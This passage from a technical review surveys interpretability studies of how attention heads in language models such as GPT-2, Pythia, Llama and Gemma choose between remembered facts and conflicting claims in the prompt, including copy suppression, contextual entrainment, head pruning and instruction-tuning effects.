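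Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL a true sentence and a false one together. The model chose the true answer 97.6% of the time, now mostly by copying it from the prompt instead of retrieving it from the country's name. Their template puts the true sentence first, which could explain part of this preference, so the result doesn't establish that the model can tell which sentence is true.

They then ranked the heads by their importance for each answer. They called the heads that matter for the remembered answer *memory heads* and those that matter for the answer in the prompt *context heads*. When they converted each head's output into words, the top word was more often the remembered capital for memory heads and the false capital for context heads. Jin and colleagues conclude that the conflict arises where later layers combine the outputs of these two groups.

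Their more careful ranking uses *path patching*, a form of activation patching that isolates one head. To score a head $h$ for its use of the prompt, they record every head's output on the normal prompt and again on an altered prompt in which a placeholder replaces "Rome". Then they rerun the normal prompt with the output of $h$ taken from the altered run and all other heads fixed at their normal outputs. The context score is the average of

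$$\left[P(\text{Rome})-P(\text{Paris})\right]-\left[P_h(\text{Rome})-P_h(\text{Paris})\right]$$

where $P_h$ is the probability after the swap. Suppose that "Rome" normally has a probability of 0.6 and "Paris" 0.3. If the swap changes them to 0.4 and 0.5, the score is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, and the head favours the prompt. If it changes them to 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the head works against the prompt. The memory score reverses the roles of the two cities, and its altered prompt replaces both mentions of "France".

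To make a model follow the prompt, Jin and colleagues set the heads with the lowest context scores to zero. To make it follow its memory, they did the same to the heads with the lowest memory scores. Removing 5% of all heads usually worked well, which in GPT-2 XL means 60 of 1,200. They chose the heads using only the capitals prompts, then tested the same heads on three other relations. Averaged over eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters (from the GPT, OPT, Pythia and LLaMA 2 families), the results were:

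| Relation | Memory answers, before | Memory answers, pruned for memory | Prompt answers, before | Prompt answers, pruned for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 49.7% | 93.7% | 50.3% | 88.8% |
| Official language | 27.2% | 71.2% | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Country of a city | 37.5% | 54.7% | 62.5% | 87.6% |
| Continent | 28.4% | 54.9% | 71.5% | 79.5% |

The effect carries over unevenly. In Pythia-6.9B, pruning heads to favor memory raised the share of remembered answers about a city's country only from 41.3% to 41.8%. In GPT-2 XL, pruning raised the share of remembered capitals from 59.2% to 97.9%, whereas the share fell to 12.5% when Jin and colleagues instead told the model to answer from memory and ignore the context.

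The method also helped slightly on a more realistic task, in which the model answers general questions using five retrieved passages. With 3% of the heads removed, the share of correct answers found rose from 45.6% to 52.2% in GPT-2 XL and from 54.8% to 58.6% in GPT-J. Jin and colleagues didn't measure how removing the heads affected the models' other abilities, and acknowledge that these heads may have other functions.

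### Where the accounts disagree

The studies disagree most about how a head can favour a remembered fact. In Jin and colleagues' account, memory heads retrieve "Paris" from "France". Ortu and colleagues found that the two most important heads in GPT-2 small suppress the false answer without promoting the true one.

The difference comes partly from how each group searched. A head that only lowers "Rome" would have a memory score near zero in Jin and colleagues' study, because the altered prompt for that score still contains "Rome". Its context score would be strongly negative, so it would be among the first heads they removed to make a model follow the prompt, though they don't describe such heads as suppressors. Both kinds of head could exist in one model, and each search would favour a different kind.

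The blocking experiment doesn't rule out suppression either. Hiding the false answer from every head made the remembered answer more likely, but it prevented both copying and suppression, so the result shows only that copying has the stronger effect.

Yu and colleagues' memory head could belong to either kind. The negative $\Delta$ and the geographical words in the head's weights are compatible with both. The method they used to split the weights determines each direction only up to its sign, so the list shows which words the head affects most but not whether it raises or lowers them. A head that suppresses the copying of place names could produce the same list. Settling this would require reporting the head's effects on "Warsaw" and "London" separately, as Ortu and colleagues did for the false answer in their prompts.

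Yu and colleagues regard their head as specific to geography, while Jin and colleagues describe theirs as universal. But Jin and colleagues' heads transfer between capitals, official languages, countries and continents, which are all geography. This is good evidence that the heads don't depend on a single relation, but only weak evidence that they would work for companies or people. Yu and colleagues' failure on CounterFact is a direct test of that wider claim, though for a single head in a different model. It is also doubtful that heads divide cleanly into memory heads and context heads, since *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found influential heads that contribute to both at once.

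Ortu and colleagues offer some reasons why they could raise the rate of factual answers so much when Yu and colleagues could not. Their prompts cover more topics and use different wording, and they changed only the attention to the false word, whereas Yu and colleagues scaled the head's entire output. The models also started with different rates of factual answers. GPT-2 small gave the true answer only 4% of the time, so weakening a dominant copying mechanism could raise that rate a lot. Pythia-1.4B already gave the remembered capital in 43% of cases, and nearly a third of its answers named neither city. Weakening the false city wouldn't necessarily correct those answers.

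Prompt design alone can greatly change how often a model gives the true answer. Pythia-6.9B, which appears in two of the studies, gave the true answer about 30% of the time on Ortu and colleagues' repeated sentences but 53.3% of the time on Jin and colleagues' questions about capitals. Ortu and colleagues scaled three heads in that model, L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8. If these were also among the heads with the lowest context scores on the capitals prompts, the two groups would have found the same mechanism under different names.

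## Replications that ask whether the heads detect falsehood or suppress copying

In GPT-2 small, the heads L10H7 and L11H10 lower the score of "Google" on the iPhone prompt. They may do this because "Google" is the false answer, or because the model is about to copy it. Ortu and colleagues' prompts can't distinguish these explanations, since the answer the model could copy is always false.

Campregher and colleagues tested the two explanations by strengthening the same heads on a true prompt, "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads detect falsehood, the model should keep answering "Apple", because the prompt contains nothing false to suppress. If the heads suppress copying, strengthening them should lower the score of "Apple" and cause mistakes.

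### What L10H7 does in ordinary text

There was already good reason to expect mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues had studied L10H7 on OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training data, where most sentences have nothing to do with contradicted facts. They describe three steps, using the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict "love" as the next word, because it has already appeared.
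2. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love", because the model is predicting that word.
3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The last two steps are visible in the head's weights. For each word in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated how L10H7 would change the logits if it attended only to that word. In 84.70% of cases, the attended word was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated which word the head would attend to most if the model were about to predict a given word. In 95.72% of cases, that was the predicted word itself. Both calculations use isolated words, which are neither true nor false.

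To see how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they deleted everything L10H7 does except lower the scores of words that the model already predicts and that appear in the text. They measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from normal, $D_{\text{kept}}$, and compared this with the distance when they replaced the head's entire direct effect with its average, $D_{\text{removed}}$:

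$$1-\frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}=76.9\%$$

Copy suppression accounts for about three quarters of the direct effect of L10H7, a head in GPT-2 small. The rest could include some sensitivity to truth, and McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly. But L10H7 also opposed the continuation of repeated sequences of random tokens more than any other head in the model, and those sequences contain no statements that could be true or false.

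One explanation they suggest for such heads is that models first learn to copy too readily and then learn to correct it. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that order in three Pythia models, using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name in only 31.7% of prompts, well below chance. Some heads were already copying the repeated name. The head that would later suppress it gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention, which rose to 85% over the next 1,000 steps.

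Dahiya and Blondin then put that head's final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The model now preferred the right name in 68.7% of prompts. They don't know why copying develops first, but training produced a strong suppressing head that works on a task where neither candidate is a false statement.

### The same heads with a true prompt

Campregher and colleagues' results matched the copying hypothesis's prediction. When they multiplied the two heads' attention to the answer in the prompt by 5, GPT-2 small gave the correct answer less than 90% of the time, and at a factor of 10, less than 70% of the time. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at a factor of 10, mostly because it continued with "the" or "also" instead.

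The same intervention does more damage to false answers. At a factor of 5, GPT-2 small repeated the false answer in fewer than half of the original prompts. That might look like some sensitivity to truth after all, but a head that ignores truth would produce the same difference. Suppose copying adds 6 to the logit of the answer in the prompt, recall adds 3 to "Apple", and an all-purpose word like "the" has a logit of 2. The heads subtract the same amount from the copied answer in both prompts:

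| Amount subtracted | False prompt: "Google" | False prompt: "Apple" | True prompt: "Apple" | Either prompt: "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | −2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Moderate suppression is enough to make "Apple" the top prediction with the false prompt. With the true prompt, recall and copying both support "Apple", so only strong suppression makes "the" more likely.

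The experiment shows that strengthening these heads doesn't generally make a model more truthful. It is weaker evidence about what they do at normal strength, where they might still act somewhat more on false words than on true ones. A direct test would compare L10H7's normal contribution to "Apple" after the true sentence with its contribution to "Google" after the false one, if the model predicted both words equally strongly.

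### Answers hidden in the subject's name

If the heads only suppress copying, the correct answers that appear when researchers strengthen the heads must come from somewhere else. In GPT-2 small, many of them probably come from the prompt. Campregher and colleagues found that the subject's name contains the true answer in 62.3% of the prompts used to test that model. Dotsinski and colleagues give examples such as "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". A model can name the maker of the Honda Aviator by copying "Honda", without having stored any fact about the scooter.

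At a factor of 10, GPT-2 small gave the factual answer in 71% of the prompts that contain it and in 23% of those that don't. There are 6,229 prompts with the answer and 3,771 without it, so about 84% of the factual answers came from prompts that contained them. In 45% of the prompts without the factual answer, the model gave neither that answer nor the false one. So for GPT-2 small, the intervention mostly replaces one word from the prompt with another.

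Pythia-6.9B depends less on such hints, which appear in 28.6% of its prompts. On prompts without them, strengthening its heads raised the share of factual answers from about 30% to about 40%, so the larger model seems to recall more facts.

The hints also affect the claim that GPT-2 small holds the true answer at the subject's position in its early layers. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic and found this pattern for cars and electronics, where product names usually begin with the company's name. For arts and entertainment, where they usually don't, the true answer was not prominent at the subject. The original finding may largely be due to company names in the prompts, such as "Honda" in "Honda Aviator".

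This is an old problem in tests of factual knowledge. *E-BERT* (2019) removed questions from an earlier benchmark if the answer was part of the subject's name, as with "Apple Watch", or if a model could guess the answer from a person's name, as with the native language of the French actor Jean Marais. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) examined 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and found that about 510 of the answers might come from such shortcuts or from the wording of the prompt.

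### Changing the wording but keeping the falsehood

A head that responds to falsehood should behave similarly however the prompt phrases the false claim. Copying depends on repetition, so it should weaken when the second sentence no longer matches the first. Campregher and colleagues reworded one or both sentences along the lines of "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." GPT-2 small gave these shares of factual answers:

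| First sentence | Second sentence | Heads unchanged | Attention multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 4.1% | 50.3% |
| "Consider" | Original | 21.9% | 76.5% |
| Original | "Consider" | 6.0% | 61.8% |
| "Consider" | "Consider" | 0.5% | 29.0% |

The false claim is the same in every row. The model almost always repeats it when both sentences use the "Consider" wording, but much less often when only the first one does.

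Dotsinski and colleagues also turned the second sentence into a question, "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 small then gave the factual answer in 49.8% of prompts with no change to its heads, compared with 5.0% for the repeated sentence. The two sets of prompts differ because the researchers kept only questions that the model could answer without the false sentence. Even so, rewording had about as much effect as multiplying the attention weights by 5.

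Combining the question format with the same attention change cut false answers from 2,171 to 175 out of 4,329. But factual answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751, and the model now gave neither answer on about 1,400 prompts. On the repeated sentences, nearly every lost false answer had become a factual one. So changing the heads' attention can remove the false answer in both formats, but what replaces it depends on the prompt.

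Changing the word at the start of the prompt has a smaller effect, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Replacing "Redefine" with "Fact Check" lowered the share of factual answers from 5.0% to 3.4%, so "Fact Check" apparently doesn't make GPT-2 small rely less on the statement that follows. "Review" lowered the share to 1.9%, while "Validate" and "Assess" raised it slightly, to just over 6%.

### Different heads for different kinds of answer

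Campregher and colleagues also asked whether the same heads matter for companies, places and languages. In GPT-2 small, the main heads always favoured the same side, but by amounts that depended far more on the kind of answer than on the kind of subject.

In Pythia-6.9B, the differences were larger. Head L24H5 favours the false answer when the answers are places but the true one when they are languages. Its average effect across all prompts is close to zero (0.03), so a search that ranks heads by their average effect would miss it. L20H18, one of the three heads that Ortu and colleagues strengthened in this model, affects places and languages but has little effect on organisations. The words its weights encode most strongly also relate to places and languages.

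A head that suppresses copying only for place names does so whether or not the sentence is true, so this selectivity doesn't make L20H18 a detector of false statements about geography.

When Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened the usual two heads in GPT-2 small, factual answers overtook false ones in only three topics: cars, computers and electronics, and internet and telecom. They suggest that other topics rely on other heads. But in cars and electronics, the true answer usually appears in the subject's name, so the model can copy it more easily than in other topics. Repeating the test only on prompts whose subject doesn't contain the answer would help distinguish between these explanations.

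### Any word in the prompt becomes more likely

Copying in the iPhone prompt might seem to depend on the repeated phrase "was developed by". However, a word can gain from its presence in the prompt even without a matching phrase. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this *contextual entrainment*. They put a sentence or a single random word before an unrelated question and measured the change in that word's logit:

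$$\Delta_w=\text{logit}(w\mid\text{with context})-\text{logit}(w\mid\text{without context})$$

Across GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, $\Delta_w$ was positive on average, even for random words. For example, putting "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes makes "Promotion" a more likely answer. Such words can become 10 to 100 times as likely, but they usually remain very unlikely.

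False statements have a stronger effect than true ones. Before a question about which continent Greece is on, "Japan is in Africa" raises the logit of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raises that of "Asia". Neither sentence is about Greece, so the false one doesn't contradict the answer to the question. This is evidence that copying depends at least partly on whether a statement is true, but the model copies false words more, whereas a mechanism that protected it from falsehoods would make it copy them less.

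False statements may cause this copying because the model gives them low probability, not because they are false. A model that has learned where Japan is will assign a high probability to "Asia" in the first sentence and a low one to "Africa", and an improbable word may have a stronger effect on later predictions. Testing true statements that the model rates as improbable would help distinguish the two explanations. If they cause as much copying as false ones, the model is responding to low probability.

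*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the same quantity in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The false statements in its prompts did contradict the right answer, as in "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question about Germany's capital.

| Context | $\Delta_w$, smallest model | $\Delta_w$, largest model |
|---|---|---|
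| False statement about the subject | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| True statement about a related subject | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 |

Kukreja and colleagues found the same directions of change in Pythia. They infer that larger models copy more readily but also get better at filtering out content that conflicts with facts learned in training. Since the boost from true statements about related subjects also shrinks, part of this filtering may depend on relevance rather than truth. They measured only outputs, so their results don't show whether copying and filtering use different heads.

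The trend for false statements is also uncertain. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much more likely a model is to produce a whole sentence when that sentence appears in its prompt. Across four newer model families, this effect grew slightly with model size when the sentence was false and shrank when it was true. They also tested the accuracy of six models, which averaged 74.1% with no context, 55.9% after a true statement about another subject, and 46.5% after a false statement about the subject of the question. But the true and false statements differ in subject as well as truth, so falsehood may not explain the whole 9-point difference.

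### Which heads do the copying

Niu and colleagues searched for the heads behind entrainment in Llama-3.1-8B by training an on/off switch for each of its 1,024 heads. The training aimed to raise the right answer as much as possible relative to the distracting word, with a penalty for each head switched off. For questions about capital cities, it switched off 36 heads. A distracting city had an average rank of 1,757 among possible next words without context and 38 with it. Switching off the 36 heads moved its average rank back to 1,290.

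Searches on other relations returned different sets of 30 to 110 heads. Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to each relation, although they noticed some overlap. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the overlap is an important part of the mechanism.

Liu and Chu ran a separate search for each of 16 relations in six models, then looked for heads that appeared in at least half of the resulting sets. These shared heads are 2% to 4% of each model's heads. The table shows the effect of switching off different sets. The entrainment column gives the average increase in the log-probability of each token when the model repeats the sentence. An increase of 2.02 makes a token about 7.5 times as likely.

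| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Change in accuracy, no context | Change in accuracy, with an irrelevant true statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | | |
| Random | 2.01 | −4.1 points | −1.8 points |
| Chosen for each relation | 0.05 | −6.8 points | +1.4 points |
| Shared | 1.11 | −2.3 points | +3.8 points |

The shared heads account for roughly half of the effect. Removing the heads chosen for each relation eliminates nearly all of it but harms ordinary answers more, perhaps because some of those heads also help recall facts.

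Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, reached a similar conclusion with 19 relations in Llama-3.1-8B, from capital cities to parts of objects. They selected a general set of 80 heads using all the relations together, and a separate set of 80 for each relation. On average, the general set shared 33 heads with each separate set, whereas two random sets would share about 6. They also point out that 75 of the 80 general heads appear in at least one separate set. That overlap is less impressive than it sounds, because about 63 would be expected if the 19 separate sets were random.

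Heads selected for one relation worked best on that relation, slightly better than average on similar relations, and slightly worse than average on unrelated ones. This supports the idea that relations share a core set of copying heads, while other heads matter more for particular relations. Both searches used true statements as the distracting context, so their results don't explain why false statements cause more copying.

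### Why strengthening two heads did little in Llama 3.1 8B

Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the iPhone experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. One head, L27H20, clearly favoured the false answer, while several heads made smaller contributions to the true one. Switching off L27H20 had only a mild effect, as did multiplying by 5 the attention of the two heads that most favoured the true answer. Factual answers rose from 15% to 22%, much less than in GPT-2 small. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may be spread over more heads, or that the logit lens may have failed to identify the important ones.

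The logit lens gave strange readings in this model. Neither answer was visible in the first 15 layers, and about half of each answer's final logit appeared in the last layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) notes that the lens is unreliable in early layers. It can also miss heads whose effects pass through later layers.

A corrected lens may not change the list of heads much, however. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) compared the direct reading with a "tuned lens", which is trained to correct for what later layers do to a vector. In Gemma-3-27B, most of the high-scoring heads were in layers 35 to 60 with both methods, and the tuned lens added two heads in layer 11. This is only indirect evidence about Llama, because the study used a different model and looked for heads that retrieve information from a text.

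There is better evidence for the other explanation, because the searches for entrainment heads switch heads off and measure the effect on the answer instead of using the logit lens. Zheng and Shi did this in Llama-3.1-8B with sets of different sizes. They measured how much of the right answer's lost lead over the distracting word came back, on the scale used in activation patching, where 1 is full recovery. Recovery was 0.21 with the 20 highest-ranked general heads off, 0.72 with 40 and 1.46 with 80. A value above 1 means that the right answer gained more than the distraction had taken away. If copying in this model depended on one or two heads, switching off 20 well-chosen ones should have restored far more than a fifth of the lost lead.

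Dispersed heads are therefore the more likely explanation, though Zheng and Shi's prompts contain a true sentence about another subject instead of a false one about the same subject. Their search also looked for heads whose removal reduces copying, so it would not find heads that suppress copying, as L10H7 does in GPT-2 small. A search using the same switching method on the iPhone prompts could show whether Llama 3.1 8B has many such heads or few.

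## Conflict heads in newer models, longer contexts and instruction-tuned models

In most experiments so far, the false claim is one short sentence, but a web page that gets a fact wrong usually repeats the claim and gives reasons for it. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li and colleagues compared these two kinds of prompt and found that some attention heads favour the prompt's claim in one and the model's stored knowledge in the other.

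### Heads that switch sides

The paper's dataset, ParaConflict, covers capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, books' authors, and companies' founders and headquarters. The terse prompts contain the false claim once, followed by the start of the same sentence, as in the iPhone prompt. The coherent prompts support the claim with a paragraph of invented evidence, such as a claim that the Russian government's website lists Tokyo as the capital.

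A Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters named the right capital in 94.1% of cases when the prompt contained no false claim. This fell to 15.1% after a terse false claim and 1.1% after a coherent passage.

Li and colleagues ranked this model's heads by their effect on terse prompts about capitals, then measured the same heads on coherent ones. These are the changes in each answer's probability for the four highest-ranked "context heads":

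| Head | Terse: prompt's answer | Terse: remembered answer | Coherent: prompt's answer | Coherent: remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

The paper is not entirely clear about whether these are the effects of a head or of removing it. Either way, L9H3 and L13H5 favour one answer when the claim is terse and the other when it is coherent, so a label like "context head" may apply to only one kind of prompt.

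Whole layers showed a similar pattern. Zeroing almost any layer's attention or feed-forward output made the remembered answer less likely when the prompt contained no false claim, and more likely after a coherent passage. This is weaker evidence because the remembered answer starts out very likely in the first case and close to impossible in the second, so almost any damage to the model would move the answer's probability towards the middle.

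### Why removing more heads can backfire

Li and colleagues also removed heads one at a time to find which removals made the remembered answer more likely. They then combined the most effective removals on coherent prompts. The probability of the remembered answer rose from 0.03 with no heads removed to 0.12 with one and 0.24 with three, but was only 0.14 with ten.

Later heads use the output of earlier heads, so removing an early head can change what a later one does. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has two layers with one head each. The two heads form an induction circuit, in which the later head uses the earlier one's output to find the word to copy, but the later head's weights also store facts. Li and colleagues prove that such a model can both copy and recall perfectly. They also show that, in a simplified setting, ordinary training produces a head that does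 both.

Suppose the later head normally adds 5 to the logit of "Google" and 1 to that of "Apple". Without the earlier head it can't find the word to copy, so it attends to "iPhone" instead and adds 4 to "Apple":

| Intervention | "Google" | "Apple" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| Remove the earlier head | 0 | 4 |
| Remove the later head | 5 − 5 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract both heads' normal outputs | 0 − 5 = −5 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

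Removing either head alone reduces the lead of "Google", so a search that tests heads one by one would select both. But removing both also leaves the model unable to recall "Apple".

The bottom row corresponds to Li and colleagues' method, Just Run Twice (JuICE). The researchers run the model on the prompt normally and save the outputs of a few chosen heads. They then run it on the same prompt again and add a multiple of each saved output, using a negative multiple for heads that favour the unwanted answer. In the example, subtracting the earlier head's output cancels it, and the later head switches to recall. Subtracting the later head's old output then reduces support for "Google" while keeping most of the new support for "Apple".

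To choose the heads, Li and colleagues used only four examples and kept heads whose effect never had the wrong sign on any kind of prompt. They compared JuICE with a version that runs the model only once and with Jin and colleagues' pruning of heads. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the six relations:

| Model | Method | No false claim | Terse claim | Coherent passage |
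|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma | Pruning | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Gemma | One run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Gemma | JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Pruning | 80.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | One run | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B | JuICE | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

Heads chosen using only capitals also worked for sports, authors and companies. This is stronger evidence of generality than Jin and colleagues had, since they tested only geographical relations. The same method can also push a model towards the prompt's answer, so the result doesn't show that these heads detect falsehood. On five datasets where the prompt's answer counts as correct, the method raised Gemma's average from 45.0% to 66.2%.

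### What instruction tuning leaves in place

Chatbots run on models that developers have trained further, usually to follow instructions. That training could create new conflict heads or change how strongly the existing ones act. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, using the ParaConflict prompts in which both answers are single tokens. Most of these prompts are about sports.

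Since instruction tuning teaches a model to do what the user wants, one might expect tuned models to accept false claims more readily. With terse claims, the opposite happened:

| Model | Terse claim accepted: base | Terse claim accepted: tuned | Coherent passage accepted: base | Coherent passage accepted: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
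| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuned models were also more likely to give neither answer. In Gemma, though, such replies rose only from 0 to 48 out of 870, far too few to explain a 50-point drop.

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning protects models against bare assertions but not against well-written misinformation. However, the coherent passages also repeat the false answer three to five times, so repetition, rather than the evidence they give, may explain why they are so effective. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found that stating a false capital twice instead of once made every Pythia model they tested prefer it in 85–97% of prompts. Testing a passage that gives evidence but names the false answer only once would help separate the effects of persuasion and repetition.

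Pandere and colleagues estimated how much a small change in each head's output would shift the difference between the two answers' logits. They listed the top ten context heads and top ten memory heads in each model. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both the base model's list and the tuned model's list, divided by the number on at least one of them. Two lists that share eight of their ten heads have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. The average overlap across both kinds of head was 0.74 in Llama, 0.60 in Qwen and 0.82 in Gemma. Only two or three heads in each family switched between context and memory after tuning.

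The 50 most important connections between components overlapped somewhat less, at 0.39 to 0.61. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly adjusts the strength of existing heads. This is compatible with the role reversals Li and colleagues found, which appeared when only the prompt changed.

Pandere and colleagues then intervened on five context heads or five memory heads at a time. They amplified the heads' outputs, replaced them with averages, or set them to zero. Across six models, this gave 36 tests, and the share of false claims the models accepted moved in the predicted direction in every one. The tests are not fully independent, since averaging and zeroing both remove the same heads. A comparison with random heads is more informative. Removing five random heads from the upper half of the network changed acceptance by at most 3 percentage points on average, while removing the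 context heads lowered it by 31 to 83 points in base models and 10 to 34 in tuned ones.

The effect looks weaker after tuning mainly because tuned models accept fewer false claims to begin with. Relative to each model's starting rate, acceptance fell by 46% before tuning and 38% after it in Llama, 64% and 55% in Qwen, and 95% and 92% in Gemma. Removing the memory heads had a smaller effect, raising acceptance by 4 to 25 percentage points. In Llama, removing some random sets of heads had at least as large an effect.

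A high overlap doesn't by itself show that tuning preserved a circuit for conflicts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlap heavily even between different tasks, and that removing them harms performance on other tasks as much as on their own. Some heads may matter for almost everything a model does.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, identified the eight heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that mattered most when a prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, and the eight that mattered most in a similar recall task. The two sets did not overlap. Removing the conflict heads reversed the model's preference in 84.3% of conflict prompts but only 0.8% of recall prompts, so these heads are fairly specific to conflict prompts, at least in this model.

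### Why tuning pushes some models the other way

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated Yu and colleagues' experiment with false capitals on 31 models and added the other five ParaConflict relations. Larger models generally gave the remembered answer more often, as Yu and colleagues had found. Further training had no consistent effect. The table shows how it changed the share of remembered answers, in percentage points:

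| Relation | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Official languages | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| Sports | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Average of all six | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

Ministral-3 Instruct moved towards memory, like Pandere and colleagues' tuned models, but Qwen3 moved away from it. These are averages, and results varied widely by model size. On sports, which dominate Pandere and colleagues' prompts, the share rose by 1.1 points in Qwen3-4B and fell by 43.0 points in Qwen3-14B.

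Differences in prompt wording probably explain part of the disagreement. For capitals, Fouilhé and colleagues followed the false claim with a question, whereas Pandere and colleagues repeated the start of the false sentence. When Fouilhé and colleagues compared five wordings, Qwen3-14B preferred the remembered capital in 0% of prompts with the question, 71.0% of prompts ending with an unfinished sentence like "The capital of Poland is", and 95.0% when that sentence began with "Of course". (The paper's abstract puts the largest effect of wording at 80 points, which fits an earlier test on Pythia models alone.) Effects this large could easily make training appear to favour memory in one format and the prompt in another.

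Both studies also gave tuned models plain text, without the formatting that marks a user's turn in a chat. This keeps the input identical for base and tuned models, but the results may not describe how the tuned models behave in ordinary use.

Another likely reason is that developers train models in different ways. Gupta and Gupta trained one starting model with nine recipes. They took the cases where a model gave either the false answer from the prompt or the answer it remembered, and measured how often it gave the false one. On CounterFact, the rate for the starting model was 55.8%. Five kinds of reinforcement learning raised it by less than 4 percentage points. Training on worked examples of following a conflicting prompt raised it to 62.0%, and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO) raised it to 64.6%. On questions like those in the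 DPO training data, DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%.

Gupta and Gupta repeated the search for the most important heads in six of the trained models, and each time found seven or eight of the starting model's top eight. If the same holds for Qwen3 and Ministral-3, the two larger studies are compatible, because training could keep the same heads and still shift the balance between them in either direction. But the starting model was already instruction-tuned, so this experiment covers only later training.

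Pandere and colleagues' finding about coherent passages also has an exception. Such passages raised the share of false answers in all 31 of Fouilhé and colleagues' models, but while the base versions of Ministral-3 gave the false answer 97% of the time, the Instruct versions did so 71% to 76% of the time. The Instruct versions' other answers weren't necessarily correct, but tuning can apparently make a model less likely to repeat a well-supported falsehood.

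### Longer prompts and negated claims

Text unrelated to the false claim can also change the answer. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of prose on plant biology between a false statement about a capital and the question. This raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 38.8 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 base model.

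When the biology text came before the false claim instead, Pythia-2.8B gave the false answer only 40.7% of the time. If the model just copied whatever it had read most recently, it should have given the false answer more often in this order, since the claim came right before the question. When the inserted text consisted of true statements about other countries' capitals, the false answer became less common as the text grew longer in Pythia models of almost every size.

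Negating the claim gives a rough test of whether a model responds to its meaning. A model that understands the statement that the capital of Poland is *not* London has no reason to answer "London". Pythia-160M preferred the named city in 96% of prompts without the "not" and 97% with it. In Pythia-12B, adding the "not" reduced the share from 51% to 9%. The larger model therefore does more than repeat a city it has just seen, though its answers don't show which components are responsible.

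### A single direction that selects the source

Many heads can affect whether a model answers from the prompt or from its memory, and the choice can still pass through one simple signal. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. Each prompt contained a false statement, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely only on it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until it could follow both instructions.

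For prompts that differed only in the instruction, patching the last token's attention outputs from one prompt into the other at layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The prompt's answer became likely only after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to carry the choice of source and the later layers seem to retrieve the answer.

To isolate that choice, they trained a single direction $u$ of length 1 in the activation after layer 16. They exchanged only the part of the activation along $u$ between two prompts with opposite instructions, and adjusted $u$ until the exchange also switched the answers. After that, they could leave out the instruction and set the value by hand:

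$$\tilde h=h-(u\cdot h)\,u+c\,u$$

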